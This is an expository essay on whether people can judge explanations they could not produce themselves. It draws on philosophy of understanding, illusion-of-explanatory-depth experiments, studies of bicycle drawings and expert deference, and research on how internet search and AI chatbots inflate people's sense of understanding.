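# Whether people can evaluate explanations they cannot themselves produce

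## Producing, following and evaluating an explanation

An explanation is an answer to a "why" or "how" question that shows what the thing explained depends on. People get most explanations from others. A doctor tells a patient why a drug should help, an engineer tells a court why a bridge fell, and a student asks a chatbot why a proof works. The people receiving these explanations usually could not have worked out the answer alone, but they still have to decide whether to accept it. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether people in this position can tell a good explanation from a bad one, partly because "could not have worked it out" and "can tell" can each mean several things.

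Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, traces the problem to Plato's dialogue *Charmides*, in which Socrates asks how anyone without medical knowledge could tell a real doctor from an impostor. A separate question is whether the patient would notice if the doctor's account of the illness were wrong. A patient who is good at spotting impostors might still be very bad at spotting a wrong explanation.

### What an explanation lets a person do

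Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, adopts the philosopher James Woodward's view that explanations answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. For example, "The bridge fell because a bolt had corroded" explains the fall if the bridge would have stood with a sound bolt. An accurate list of everything that happened to the bridge that morning may not explain the fall, because most items on it made no difference to whether the bridge fell.

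Ylikoski treats understanding as an ability. People show it by controlling a thing (repairing it or building another), by predicting what it will do, or by stating the principles on which it works. The more what-if questions they can answer, and the more varied the questions, the deeper their understanding. People can feel they understand something when they lack this ability. Psychologists call one such error the illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency to believe one can explain how something works in more detail than one can.

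The dependence need not be causal. Nothing causes 2 × 2 to equal 4, but we can still ask why it does. The philosopher Stephen Grimm, whose view the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses in *Understanding in Epistemology*, also allows other kinds of dependence, such as that of a whole on its parts. If only causal dependence counted, mathematical proofs could not explain anything.

### A cylinder lock

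A common pin-type cylinder lock has a metal plug, which contains the keyhole, inside a fixed housing. Turning the plug moves the bolt. A row of holes, usually five or six, runs down through the housing into the plug. Each hole holds two small pins, one on top of the other, with a spring above them. Without a key, the springs push the upper pins partway into the plug, so the pins cross the boundary between plug and housing and stop the plug from turning. A key lifts each pair of pins by an amount that depends on the notch beneath it. The right key lifts every pair until the break between its two pins lines up with the boundary, so no pin crosses the boundary and the plug can turn.

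With this account, a person can answer what-if questions. If one notch were too deep, an upper pin would still be in the way. If it were too shallow, the lower pin would rise into the housing and block the plug from the other side. If somebody took out all the upper pins, a screwdriver would open the door.

To *produce* the explanation is to find it and state it without being shown it. Someone might do this by sawing a lock in half, or by experimenting with keys and thinking hard. Very few people who carry keys have done either. Many would say they know how a lock works, but that can mean knowing how to use one or knowing its mechanism. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* illustrates how easily people confuse the two with the example of someone who asks *How does this work?* while trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker. That person wants instructions, not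 an explanation of short-range radio.

To *follow* the explanation is to understand each step and how the steps connect when somebody gives it. Most adults can follow an explanation of how a lock works in a few minutes, or faster with a drawing.

To *evaluate* an explanation is to judge, more reliably than by guessing, whether it is correct and whether it explains what it claims to explain. Suppose a neighbour offers a plausible rival account of how a pin tumbler lock works, in which the key pushes the pins up out of the way and the plug is free to turn once they are all high enough. An uncut key, which has no notches, would push the pins higher than any other key, so on this account it ought to open every lock it can enter. Anyone who has watched a shop cut a key knows that it does not. A person who could never have discovered the mechanism can therefore reject a false explanation of it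 using one inference and one familiar fact.

This success is limited. The uncut key rules out the neighbour's account, but it doesn't rule out any number of false accounts that nobody has thought of yet (the notches might press on hidden switches), so the true one is not the only one left. A single failed prediction can be enough to reject a bad explanation, but accepting a good one on its content takes more than that.

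A person *accepts the explanation on trust* when they believe it because a locksmith said so. They may hold the same true beliefs as someone who followed and tested the explanation. The difference between them shows when something changes, such as when a copied key sticks and the locksmith is away.

### Three things to check

Evaluation covers at least three questions, and people can be well placed for one and badly placed for another.

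Evaluating an explanation includes checking whether its statements are true. For example, it is false that the springs in a pin tumbler lock hold the pins up, clear of the plug. To notice this error in an explanation of the lock, an evaluator has to know or find out which way the springs push.

True statements can still leave a gap in an explanation. "The lock opens because the key fits" is true but explains almost nothing, since "fits" means little more than "opens it". Longer versions can have the same defect. One can say truly that the key lifts the pins and that the plug turns when they reach the right heights, without mentioning that each pin comes in two pieces, which is what makes a height right. A listener who knows nothing about locks can catch this by asking "right for what?", but listeners often fail to ask. Ylikoski lists several reasons why even scientists miss such gaps. One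 is circular reasoning that is hard to see until someone writes out the whole argument. Another is a habit of confusing how well the evidence supports a hypothesis with how much the hypothesis explains, so a person who is sure that a statement is true may think it explains more than it does.

Evaluating an explanation includes checking whether it describes the thing in question and not something similar. The lock on a desk drawer often looks like a small version of the one on the front door, but many drawer locks use flat sliding wafers instead of paired pins. Someone who explains such a lock by paired pins gives a complete account that is true of many locks but wrong about this one. Reading the explanation closely will not reveal the error. One has to open the lock or find something that pin locks and wafer locks do differently. The same question arises for AI systems, where researchers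 call an explanation faithful if it describes what produced the system's behaviour, rather than only sounding plausible.

A listener can sometimes spot a gap from the explanation alone. Detecting a falsehood requires knowledge of the world, and detecting a misdirected explanation requires access to the particular object it is meant to explain. A clever listener who lacks both can therefore be good at spotting gaps but unable to detect the other two faults.

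### Judging the content and judging the source

All of that is *direct* evaluation, which examines the explanation's content. *Indirect* evaluation examines its source, for instance by checking the explainer's track record or whether other experts agree.

Goldman illustrates the difference with a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror did not see the crime and has no reliable opinion about it, but can still find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good their eyesight is. In another case, a man sits in a parked car with his eyes shut and listens to somebody describe the passing traffic, which gives him some reason to believe the descriptions. When he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold, he loses that reason, even though he has not yet learned anything about the traffic.

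Indirect evaluation differs from simple trust because the person has checked something. The philosopher John Hardwig described a layperson's reliance on an expert as necessarily "blind". Goldman disagrees, arguing that evidence about a speaker can strengthen or destroy a listener's justification for believing what the speaker says. He leaves open the harder question of whether laypeople can get evidence about a physicist that is as good as a juror's evidence about a witness.

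Scientists, like laypeople, sometimes evaluate explanations indirectly. Ylikoski argues that scientists are not really competent to evaluate work outside their own narrow specialty, so they rely on signs such as reputation and the general standing of the field.

In practice people mix the two routes. *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim* (Tešić and Hahn, 2023) reports five experiments on how explaining a claim affects people's confidence in it. When the experimenters varied the explainer's reliability, both reliability and the presence of an explanation affected confidence. In the last experiment, an explanation made more difference when it came from an unreliable source than from a reliable one. A natural reading is that people already largely believe a trusted speaker's claim without an explanation, so the explanation has less to add.

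Two of the earlier experiments complicate the distinction. Giving an explanation also changed how reliable participants thought the explainer was, and this change accounted for part of the effect on confidence. So a listener who believes they are weighing the content may be relying on an impression of the speaker. The experiments measured how confident people became, not whether that confidence was justified. They are therefore good evidence that both routes influence belief, but they don't provide evidence that either one helps people tell good explanations from bad.

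### Three ways of being unable to produce an explanation

"Could not have produced it" is also ambiguous, and the answer to the whole question may depend on which meaning is in play.

Some people could not have found an explanation themselves but can follow it easily once they see it, because they no longer have to search for it. People who read about locks are usually in this position, and the example of the uncut key suggests that they can do a fair amount of direct evaluation.

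Some people *cannot restate* the explanation even after someone has shown it to them. Ten minutes later, they cannot say why the pins come in pairs. They seem less likely to be able to evaluate the explanation, because the test with the uncut key required remembering it and drawing a consequence from it. They may still manage with the diagram in front of them. Ylikoski points out that scientists rely heavily on diagrams, notation and other external aids, so it would be odd to require an evaluator to work entirely from memory.

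Some people could produce the explanation *only after years of training*. Goldman's novices, for example, lack the time, money or ability to become experts before they have to make up their minds. Whether an untrained listener can follow the explanation depends largely on what the training teaches. If it mainly teaches people where to look for explanations, the listener may be able to follow one that someone else has found. If it teaches the concepts in which the explanation is written, the listener cannot follow it and can do little except evaluate it indirectly. A specialist's diagnosis can be of either kind, depending on the disease.

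### Whether the abilities come apart

The philosopher Alison Hills has an account of understanding on which following and producing belong together. To understand why something is so, on this view, is to have a cluster of abilities, six of them in the summary by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Take the fact that a certain key turns a certain lock, and the reason, that its notches bring every break between pins to the boundary. Someone who understands why the key turns can:

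1. follow another person's explanation of it;
2. explain it in their own words;
3. infer from the reason that the key will turn;
4. make the matching inference in a similar case, for instance that a key with one notch too deep will not turn;
5. supply the reason when given the fact;
6. supply the reason in a similar case, for instance when a copied key sticks.

On the plainest reading, a person who lacks any of the six abilities does not understand why. Hills allows that people have these abilities to different degrees, and that some cases may require further ones. The last ability is the closest to producing an explanation in the full sense, since nobody has told the person why the copied key sticks.

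Philosophers dispute what kind of ability this is. Sullivan (2018) argues that constructing explanations and drawing conclusions take the same cognitive abilities as ordinary knowledge of facts, and are unlike practical know-how. Morita (2024), in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, denies that understanding why reduces to knowing the cause, because we judge knowledge by how someone came by the belief and understanding by what they have achieved. Christoph Kelp raises a more radical doubt by imagining a being that knows everything but never infers or predicts anything, and still seems to understand the world. Defenders of ability accounts can deny that it understands, but this will not persuade anyone who shares Kelp's intuition.

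Hills's list omits evaluation, but Kareem Khalifa argues that it should be included. On Khalifa's account, understanding requires true beliefs of the form "this explains that", these beliefs must come from a reliable ability, and such an ability involves telling correct explanations from incorrect ones. The last step is the weak point. Suppose a locksmith explains every lock by paired pins and works in a town where every lock has them. The locksmith is always right there, but would be wrong in a town full of wafer locks, because the ability never included telling one kind of explanation from the other.

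If Hills and Khalifa are both right, a person who understands can both produce and evaluate explanations. But that doesn't imply that someone who cannot produce explanations cannot evaluate them. On Hills's account, that person falls short of understanding, but they might still be better than chance at telling when an explanation is wrong.

Conversely, a student can recite a memorised proof perfectly without being able to evaluate a similar one. The standard proof that the square root of 2 is irrational supposes that it equals a fraction a/b in lowest terms. Then a² = 2b², so a² is even, so a is even, and a little more algebra shows that b is even too, which contradicts "lowest terms". Now suppose someone offers the student the same proof for the square root of 8, where a² = 8b², so 8 divides a², so 8 divides a, and the same algebra shows that 8 divides b. The square root of 8 is irrational,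 but the proof is invalid because 8 can divide a² without dividing a, as it does when a is 4. A student who has only memorised the words will probably accept the proof, and can't detect the error from the conclusion, which is true. Reciting an explanation is therefore poor evidence of being able to evaluate one, though it isn't *producing* one in the strict sense either, since the student was shown the proof first.

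People often cite the critic who cannot write a novel as proof that judging is separable from making. The example is suggestive, but a novel is not an explanation, and without an independent test of quality, it is hard to establish which of two disagreeing critics did better than guessing. The critic is also no novice, having read perhaps a thousand novels closely. At most, the example shows that the training that makes a good judge can differ from the training that makes a good producer, and a patient listening to a doctor's explanation usually has neither.

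## How little one person can explain

People who lack the training to explain something could still know when to defer to others if they knew what they lacked, but often they don't. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood ordinary objects, then asked them to write explanations of those objects. After trying, people judged their own understanding to be worse than they had first thought. Rozenblit and Keil named this overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth, and most later experiments on it are variations on theirs.

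### The experiment

The experimenters first taught participants a rating scale from 1 (shallow understanding) to 7 (deep, expert understanding), using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Participants had therefore seen a detailed account of a mechanism before they rated anything, which matters for a later dispute.

Participants then rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step explanation in which each cause led to the next, and rated their understanding again. Next they answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and gave another rating. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), who followed the same procedure in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, asked, for example, how pulling the handle of a manual air pump makes air enter the chamber. Participants then read a short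 expert explanation and, with that full answer for comparison, rated again how well they had understood the thing at the start.

Ratings fell as the procedure went on, and according to Ylikoski many participants were shocked at their own ignorance. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, cite a calculation from two of the original studies that ratings dropped by 0.49 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect by the usual conventions. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average person who has just tried to explain something gives a lower rating than about 69% of people gave beforehand. With a drop of this size, many people could still have judged themselves correctly.

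Rozenblit and Keil ran the same test on facts such as the names of capital cities, procedures such as cooking pasta, and the plots of films. They wanted to check whether the drop was specific to explanations, since people might be overconfident about everything or lower their ratings whenever they are asked twice. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz summarise the result as no overestimation for procedures and much less for facts and stories. Keil (2003), in *Folkscience*, attributes the difference to features of explanatory understanding that other knowledge lacks, and also connects the illusion with people's reliance on what others know.

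All these numbers are self-ratings. A falling rating shows that someone changed their mind, but it doesn't measure how bad the explanation was.

### Drawing a bicycle

Rebecca Lawson, a psychologist at the University of Liverpool, tested people's knowledge of bicycles directly. She gave them an unfinished sketch of a bicycle and asked them to add the missing parts of the frame, the pedals and the chain. Then, for each part, they chose from four pictures the one that showed it in its usual place. Lawson counted only drawing errors that would have seriously impaired the bicycle. A common error was running the chain around both wheels, so it would have to stretch whenever the rider steered.

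| Who took the test | Made at least one drawing error | Chose at least one wrong picture |
|---|---|---|
| 81 non-experts | 44% | 40% |
| 94 non-experts, told to think about how a bicycle works | 60% | 55% |
| 68 cycling experts | 9% | 13% |
| 58 non-experts with a real bicycle in view | 16% | 12% |

The hint given to the second group did not help, and Lawson attributes most of that group's higher error rate to a difference in who took part. Lack of contact with bicycles does not explain the non-experts' errors well, since nearly all of them had learned to ride one. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* cites the study as showing that most people, including many experts, could not place the parts correctly. "Many experts" is too strong, since about one in ten of the experts made errors.

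The right-hand column shows how people did when choosing a picture, which is closer to evaluating than to producing. They did better than if they had guessed at random, which would have made them wrong about each part 75% of the time. The two non-expert groups without a bicycle in view got the chain wrong 28% and 43% of the time. But seeing the right answer next to three wrong ones helped them surprisingly little, given that a moment's thought about steering is enough to reject a chain around the front wheel.

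Participants made more errors when choosing a picture of the frame than when drawing it. In the first group, 12% drew an unworkable frame and 26% chose a wrong picture, so at least 14% drew an acceptable frame but chose a wrong picture. The scoring may explain some of this, because a drawing counted as wrong only if the frame joined the two wheels, which makes steering impossible, and a vague drawing could pass. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that anyone who can produce something passable can also recognise it.

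### Children, graduates and Newton

Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, studied 48 children from each of kindergarten, second grade and fourth grade. The two older groups clearly showed the illusion of explanatory depth, so it is present by about age seven or eight, well before children have had any technical education.

Education does not reliably remove this illusion either. Gaviria and Corredor describe work by Matthew Fisher and Keil in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, such as the laws of thermodynamics, but not everyday topics, such as how WiFi works. The graduates may have done this because they remembered having once known the material. Lawson's cyclists, by contrast, look at chains and pedals every week and would soon notice an error. Both groups can be called experts, but the illusion may depend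 on how recently someone had to use the knowledge.

Working scientists also overestimate how well they understand things, according to Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*. One of their examples is Isaac Newton, who in the 1690s had to say which was most probable: at least one six from six dice, at least two from twelve, or at least three from eighteen. He correctly calculated that the first is the most likely, at about 67%, but the reason he gave in words was wrong. Checking his answer would not have exposed the mistake, but his reason would have produced wrong answers if applied to slight variants of the problem.

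Ylikoski gives reasons to think that scientists are in a worse position than the participants in the experiments. A scientist at the edge of a field has no expert text to show what a full explanation looks like. Journals also have detailed guidelines for presenting data and methods but none for presenting explanations, which are often vague or only implied and tend to end up in the discussion section.

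### Knowing what it does and knowing how

Psychologists have proposed several causes, and the best tested is that people mistake knowing what a thing does for knowing how it does it. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz asked some participants to compare a zipper with similar things before explaining it. The participants readily named buttons, Velcro and staples, which also hold things together, but very seldom described how a zipper does so. Someone who knows only what a zipper does could honestly rate their understanding at 5 and then discover that the experimenter had meant the mechanism.

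To test this, Silk-Eglit and Kurtz asked some of their 83 students to rate how well they generally understood each object, as in the original study, and asked the others to rate how deeply they understood its physical and mechanical workings. The drop was 0.60 standard deviations smaller with the second wording. It disappeared for the air pump and shrank for the zipper. However, the study used only those two objects, and its combined analysis seems to treat each student's two ratings as coming from different people, which makes the result look more certain than it is. An earlier experiment by Adam Alter and colleagues found a similar effect. People asked how well they understood how a ballpoint pen's parts enable it to work showed less of an illusion than people asked how well they understood how the pen works.

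The experiments in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* involved no writing. In one, 329 students rated their understanding of 41 devices, each shown in a photograph. Half the students saw the devices whole, and half saw them opened up or taken apart. The average rating was 5.37 out of 7 in the first group and 4.22 in the second. The second group's ratings were lower for every device except a spray bottle, where the two groups barely differed. In a second experiment, students saw no pictures and answered true-or-false questions without learning whether they were right. Questions about mechanisms lowered their ratings compared with questions about use.

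Participants in these two experiments had not tried and failed to explain anything. Just reminding them that devices have internal parts changed their ratings by more than a point, similar in size to the drop after people write an explanation. A natural conclusion is that the illusion is mostly a misunderstanding between experimenter and participant.

Two facts stand in the way. Tides and earthquakes have no function that anyone could confuse with their mechanism, and Rozenblit and Keil found the illusion for natural phenomena as well. It was somewhat larger for devices, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance, and they concluded that the confusion plays a small part. The other fact is the training. Participants in the original experiment had seen an example of a mechanistic explanation before they gave their first rating, so they had less reason to misread the question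 than students who had only a scale running from "not at all" to "extremely well". (Someone working through 48 ratings may of course drift back to the everyday meaning of "understand".)

### Visible parts and missing end points

Rozenblit and Keil also found that people gave higher first ratings to devices with a larger share of visible parts. According to Ylikoski, they think people confuse what they already know with what they could work out by looking. Lawson's fourth group supports this interpretation, since non-experts with a real bicycle in the room did about as well as the cycling experts. In a sense, their confidence is misplaced only when they have no bicycle to look at.

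The evidence for this cause is mixed. Devices with mostly visible parts also tend to have fewer parts, and may be easier to understand for that reason. The students who saw devices taken apart gave lower rather than higher ratings. Familiarity could reconcile the two findings, since people see a bicycle chain every day but the inside of a stapler surprises them. No experiment described here tests that directly.

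Another proposed cause is that explanations have no obvious end point. Someone who tries to name the capital of Hungary either comes up with a name or notices that they can't. But someone who asks themselves how a car stops can answer "the brakes slow it down" and feel finished, even though the explanation could continue to the brake lines and pads, and then to why friction turns motion into heat. Keil suggests that the small rush of insight at one level leads people to assume they understand the levels below it too.

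People also rarely have to explain how things work, so they have little record of success or failure at it. Someone who tries to make pasta finds out within the hour whether they know how, but a person can use zippers for decades without finding out that they can't explain how one works.

### Explaining something else

In a series of preregistered experiments, Ethan Meyers and colleagues had people explain one thing and re-rate their understanding of another, and found that those ratings fell. The usual account of why ratings fall, that explaining something exposes gaps in a person's knowledge of it, is therefore at best incomplete. Someone who gets stuck explaining how a zipper works may conclude that they know less about zippers than they thought, but getting stuck can't reveal a gap in their knowledge of tides.

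After finding that they were wrong about zippers, people may reasonably suspect that they were wrong about other things too. Or writing the explanation may have taught them what the experimenter means by "understand", and they then apply that stricter meaning everywhere. It is less likely that people lower any rating when asked for it again, because ratings don't fall for procedures or for things that are easy to explain.

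People can lower their ratings even without explaining anything. The Psychologist describes experiments in which participants only reflected on whether they could explain an object step by step. This reduced overconfidence more than an instruction to reflect carefully on how the object works, and it worked less well when the experimenters left out the words "in a step-by-step, causally connected manner". The researchers think the wording makes people notice how complex the object is and how many gaps there are in their understanding. But the wording also specifies what kind of understanding the question is about, so a change in how participants read the scale would explain the result equally well.

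A changed reading of the question explains only part of the drop. If it explained all of it, the first ratings would have been correct answers to a different question, and there would be no illusion. But the drop persists for natural phenomena, and for the zipper it shrank but did not vanish when the wording was explicit. A fair guess is that the ambiguity of "understand" causes a good part of the drop for household devices and less of it for tides and earthquakes. The dispute is about what people claim to understand, and nobody in it argues that people's explanations are good.

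The basic effect has replicated well in adults and children, and for government policies as well as devices. In the policy version, people who explained how a policy would work lowered their ratings, while people who listed reasons for supporting it did not. It is less clear who has the illusion most, and when. Gaviria and Corredor had earlier found that people overestimate their understanding more on topics they feel they ought to know about. In their 2024 experiment, with 255 Colombian students and events from national history, that feeling had no direct effect on the illusion, and neither did loading the students' memory while they made their first ratings. Students who did worse on the memory tasks showed a larger illusion, but this result came from an exploratory analysis and needs a separate test.

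### Reading an explanation from an AI

The experiments expose the illusion by making people produce an explanation, or at least imagine doing so. People who only read an explanation don't have to do either. Someone who asks a chatbot how a heat pump works gets a fluent answer when they would otherwise have tried to work it out and got stuck. Shiffrin and colleagues expect easily obtained AI answers to enlarge the illusion, but they offer this as a conjecture rather than an experimental result.

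Findings from other media make the conjecture plausible. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* describes a study in which people who watched a video of a pilot landing a plane became more confident that they could land one safely themselves. A professional pilot called the video "100% useless" for that purpose. People also believe they understand things better when they have internet access. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* suggests that viewers mistake understanding what they can observe for understanding the underlying mechanism. This applies Keil's point about levels to teaching.

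People do learn from reading and from videos, so feeling that they understand more isn't in itself an illusion. An experiment on AI explanations would have to compare how much readers think they have learned with how well they answer questions that the text didn't answer. How people use the chatbot probably matters too. If they have it ask them to explain the heat pump back, they do much the same exercise that lowers self-ratings in the laboratory.

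### Confidence in one's own judgement

Most of these experiments concern people's confidence that they can produce explanations. People could be wrong about that and still be right that they would recognise a good explanation. Lawson's data partly test this, because her error count combined the drawings with the choices between pictures. People who rated their knowledge of bicycles higher beforehand did make fewer errors, but the correlations were only between 0.35 and 0.43, so differences in confidence accounted for 12 to 18% of the variation in errors. People learned little from the test about how well they had done, as the average rating fell only from 4.6 to 4.5 in the first group and from 4.2 to 4.0 in the second.

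Rhodes and colleagues studied explanations more directly by giving people a flawed scientific report to read. Afterwards, those who scored low on cognitive reflection, the tendency to check an answer that comes to mind easily, reported a better understanding of the mechanism than high scorers did.

A person's confidence that they can judge an explanation is only weak evidence that they can. They would learn more by testing the explanation with a what-if question. For example, anyone shown a drawing of a bicycle with a chain around both wheels can reject it by asking what happens to the chain when the rider turns left, regardless of how confident they felt about bicycles beforehand.

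## Explanations shared among people, and how people choose whom to believe

The volunteers in these experiments had to explain zippers and bicycles alone. Outside a laboratory, people rarely have to, because they can ask somebody who knows. A driver whose car takes too long to stop knows that the brakes matter. A mechanic knows that worn pads grip badly, and an engineer at the company that made the pads knows why that material wears as it does. In this *division of explanatory labour*, the parts of an explanation are spread over many people and tools, and no one holds all of it. Ignorance does much less harm as a result, but the driver still has to decide whose account to accept, usually without being able to check it.

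### Relying on what other people know

The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out in the 1970s that even ordinary words depend on other people's knowledge. Many English speakers can't tell an elm from a beech, yet when they say "elm" they refer to elms, because some people can tell the difference and everyone else defers to them. *Cognitive Neuroscience Meets the Community of Knowledge* (Sloman, Patterson and Barbey, 2021) applies the point to whole sentences. Someone who says that zirconium comes after yttrium in the periodic table says something true and precise, even if they have forgotten what zirconium is. Philosophers still argue over Putnam's conclusion that meanings lie partly outside the speaker's head, but you can accept his observation about deference without accepting that conclusion.

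John Hardwig (1985) made a similar claim about knowledge. A layperson who accepts an expert's conclusion usually doesn't have the expert's reasons for it. In Goldman's summary, the layperson lacks some or all of the premises, is in a poor position to judge how well they support the conclusion, and doesn't know most of the objections that might defeat the argument. Hardwig thought that "blind" trust could still give the layperson knowledge. Goldman points out that the trust need not be blind, because a layperson who lacks the expert's reasons can still have reasons to think that the expert has good ones. For example, a patient may not know why a drug lowers blood pressure but have excellent evidence that the cardiologist does.

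A patient who takes a medicine on trust, without understanding how it works, doesn't know what to do after missing a dose if the doctor is unavailable. For this reason, Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, call trust an inferior substitute for explanation. The same problem is one of the difficulties with informed consent.

Truong and colleagues use a mathematical model to show that explaining more can fail even when the expert and the listener are both honest, motivated and perfectly clear. Suppose the expert has N concepts and the listener shares K of them, but the expert doesn't know which. The expert tries concepts one at a time until they reach a shared one, and builds the explanation from there. If any concept can follow any other, the expected number of attempts is N / (K + 1). With 1,000 concepts, that is 100 attempts if they share 9 and 10 attempts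 if they share 99. Each failure is also evidence that they share less than they had hoped, so it can be rational to give up even though a shared concept exists.

In one example, an engineer has to explain a diagnostic program to a doctor during a consultation. The program combines the verdicts of many decision trees. The doctor would probably understand if the engineer compared this to getting second opinions, but the engineer starts with the mathematics and runs out of time. If anything, the model understates the problem, because it assumes that a listener will accept a chain of links of any length once it starts from something familiar.

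Scientists depend on each other in the same way. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2010) describes a researcher on cell movement who relies on experts in microscopy and gene regulation, who in turn rely on experts in optics and protein synthesis, and so on. Most brain-scanning researchers have only a modest grasp of how the signal processing produces their results. People who work on large engineered systems divide the labour even more finely.

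Keil argues that laypeople get by with a coarse outline of how things work and a sense of who would know the rest. This sense develops early. In a preliminary study, 25 adults and 77 children rated how much each of twelve topics needed an expert. There was a lot to know about half the topics, such as dogs that are good at hunting, and almost nothing to know about the others, such as dogs with red collars. Kindergartners saw the difference only for man-made things, second graders also saw it for natural ones, and fourth graders did nearly as well as adults. The study was small, with two pairs of topics of each kind, and some children may have rejected experts on teddy-bear-shaped clouds because they doubted that such clouds exist.

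In a later study, children heard two people claim to know about an unfamiliar tool or animal, and had to say which one really did. For tools, even kindergartners tended to pick the person who talked about shape, size and fragility over the one who talked about colour and surface markings. For animals, they showed no such preference, and Keil concedes that they may have been guessing. Children who made good choices often could say almost nothing about why they made them.

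A person can know what kind of thing an explanation should mention without knowing the explanation. That is enough to reject an astrologer's account of a brain disorder, but not to choose between two neurologists who disagree, since both will mention the right kind of thing.

People in traditional cultures also rely on experts whose explanations they cannot fully check. Lightner, Heckelsmiller and Hagen (2021), in *Ethnoscientific expertise and knowledge specialisation in 55 traditional cultures*, analysed 547 passages of ethnographic text about experts. Experts in skills such as toolmaking were often generous teachers. Medical experts more often kept their methods secret and dealt with problems that were rare and serious. Patients could see whether they recovered, but not how the healer had chosen the treatment or whether the healer's explanation of the illness was right.

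### Feeling that one understands because others do

Routinely relying on other people seems to affect what people think they themselves understand. Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb tested this in four online experiments, reported in *Your Understanding Is My Understanding* (2016). They invented natural phenomena, such as a new kind of glowing rock and a weather system that rains helium, and described them briefly without explaining them. Readers learned either that scientists understood the phenomenon or that scientists did not, and then rated their own understanding from 1 to 7.

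In the first experiment in Brown University's *Believing that others understand helps us feel that we do* (2016), ratings from 69 people averaged 2.42 when scientists understood the phenomenon and 1.79 when scientists didn't. Neither version contained anything about how the rock glowed.

The second experiment, with 106 people, added a version in which scientists understood the phenomenon but couldn't share the explanation because it was a government secret. The average rating was 1.93 when scientists understood and could share the explanation, 1.77 when they understood but had to keep it secret, and 1.63 when they didn't understand. Sloman and Rabb concluded that other people's knowledge raises the ratings only if readers could in principle access it.

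Readers might also be embarrassed to admit ignorance of something that others understand, or they might be rating how understandable the phenomenon is rather than how well they understand it. In the third experiment, Sloman and Rabb told some of their 244 participants that such phenomena were easy to understand and told others that they were hard. If either interpretation were right, this should have changed the effect, but it didn't. In the fourth experiment, with 257 participants, they shortened the descriptions and reminded readers that a description is not an explanation. The average ratings were 2.10 and 1.90.

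A fifth of a point is a small difference on a seven-point scale, and all of these averages are near the bottom, so readers mostly knew that they didn't understand glowing rocks. The experiments show that other people's knowledge raises people's ratings of their own understanding, but not that the effect is large enough to explain the high ratings people give themselves for zippers.

The effect does seem to be real. Fullerton, Sloman and Chan, in *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*, found it in China as well. Jones and Haga (2025), in *You Understand, So I Understand*, replicated it with 291 Americans, each of whom read two short news items, one about humming stalactites and one about rocks that melt in water. One item said that scientists had explained the phenomenon and the other said that they hadn't. Readers reported better understanding when scientists understood, and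 also more ability to explain the phenomenon, more belief that it existed and more trust in the source. What scientists knew accounted for about 12% of the variation in understanding. (The published averages are change scores, so they can't be compared with Sloman and Rabb's.)

Jones and Haga also asked readers whether they had received an explanation. None had, but readers were more inclined to say they had when they read that scientists understood the phenomenon, and this effect was larger than the effect on understanding. Jones and Haga conclude that readers hadn't mistaken the description for an explanation, since both versions contained a description. But the result could equally suggest the opposite, because reading that scientists have thoroughly explained a cave formation may leave some readers with the impression that somebody has explained it to them.

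Half the items came from a local newspaper and half from an academic journal, but the source made no difference to readers' understanding, belief or trust. One sentence at the top of each short text identified the source. Readers could easily have overlooked it, but it was the only information they had about the source.

In a second study, 396 people read scientific testimony from a forensic evaluator in a mock court hearing. When the expert understood the science, participants thought better of both the science and the expert and gave them more weight. Feeling similar to the expert accounted for part of the effect, which fits the idea that people borrow understanding from a community they feel they belong to. An expert who understands the science should carry more weight than one who doesn't, but a witness might also get that extra weight just by claiming to understand it.

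### Searching the internet

Searching online also leads people to count what they can look up as part of what they know, as Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil found in nine experiments published in 2015. To account for what people learn from the explanations they find, Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, had a comparison group read the same explanations without searching for them. The people who had searched still rated their ability to explain higher.

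*People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own* (Ward, 2021) found a similar effect on memory. People who had used Google to answer general knowledge questions then overestimated how much they would know without it. Speed may be part of the cause, since *Search Fluency Mistaken for Understanding* (Hamilton and Qi) found that easier retrieval increased people's confidence in their own knowledge. A chatbot is faster than a search engine and leaves less for the user to piece together, so its effect is probably at least as strong, though none of these studies tested one.

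This confidence can cost money. In a 2017 Nautilus extract from their book *The Knowledge Illusion*, Sloman and Philip Fernbach describe an experiment in which participants looked up answers to simple questions about finance, such as what a share is, and then played an investment game where the answers were no help. They bet a lot more on their own performance than people who hadn't searched, but they played no better and ended up with less money.

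### Where the explanation is

Keil's work suggests a kinder reading of this apparent overconfidence. People who think they understand how a heat pump works are right that an explanation exists and that they could get it, and are wrong only about where it is. Fisher told KQED, in *Internet Searches May Make You Think You're Smarter Than You Are*, that people think the information is leaking into their heads when it is really "stored somewhere else entirely".

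On this reading, the feeling of understanding is often a good guide to action. Keil gives the example of someone who can't tell silver from platinum but is confident that an expert would call a certain ring silver. That person can still infer, for instance, that the ring will tarnish. Sloman and Rabb's secrecy condition also supports this reading. If people were merely confusing themselves with scientists, it shouldn't have mattered whether the scientists were allowed to talk.

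How far this excuses people depends on how easily they could get the explanation. Sloman and colleagues call a person's awareness of where to find a piece of information an *epistemic pointer*. A pointer can be precise (Einstein's manuscript on special relativity) or almost useless (some physics professor knows it). Someone with no idea where to look has only a placeholder, and Sloman and colleagues suspect that most of the knowledge people rely on takes this form. If so, people are often also too optimistic when they think they could find out.

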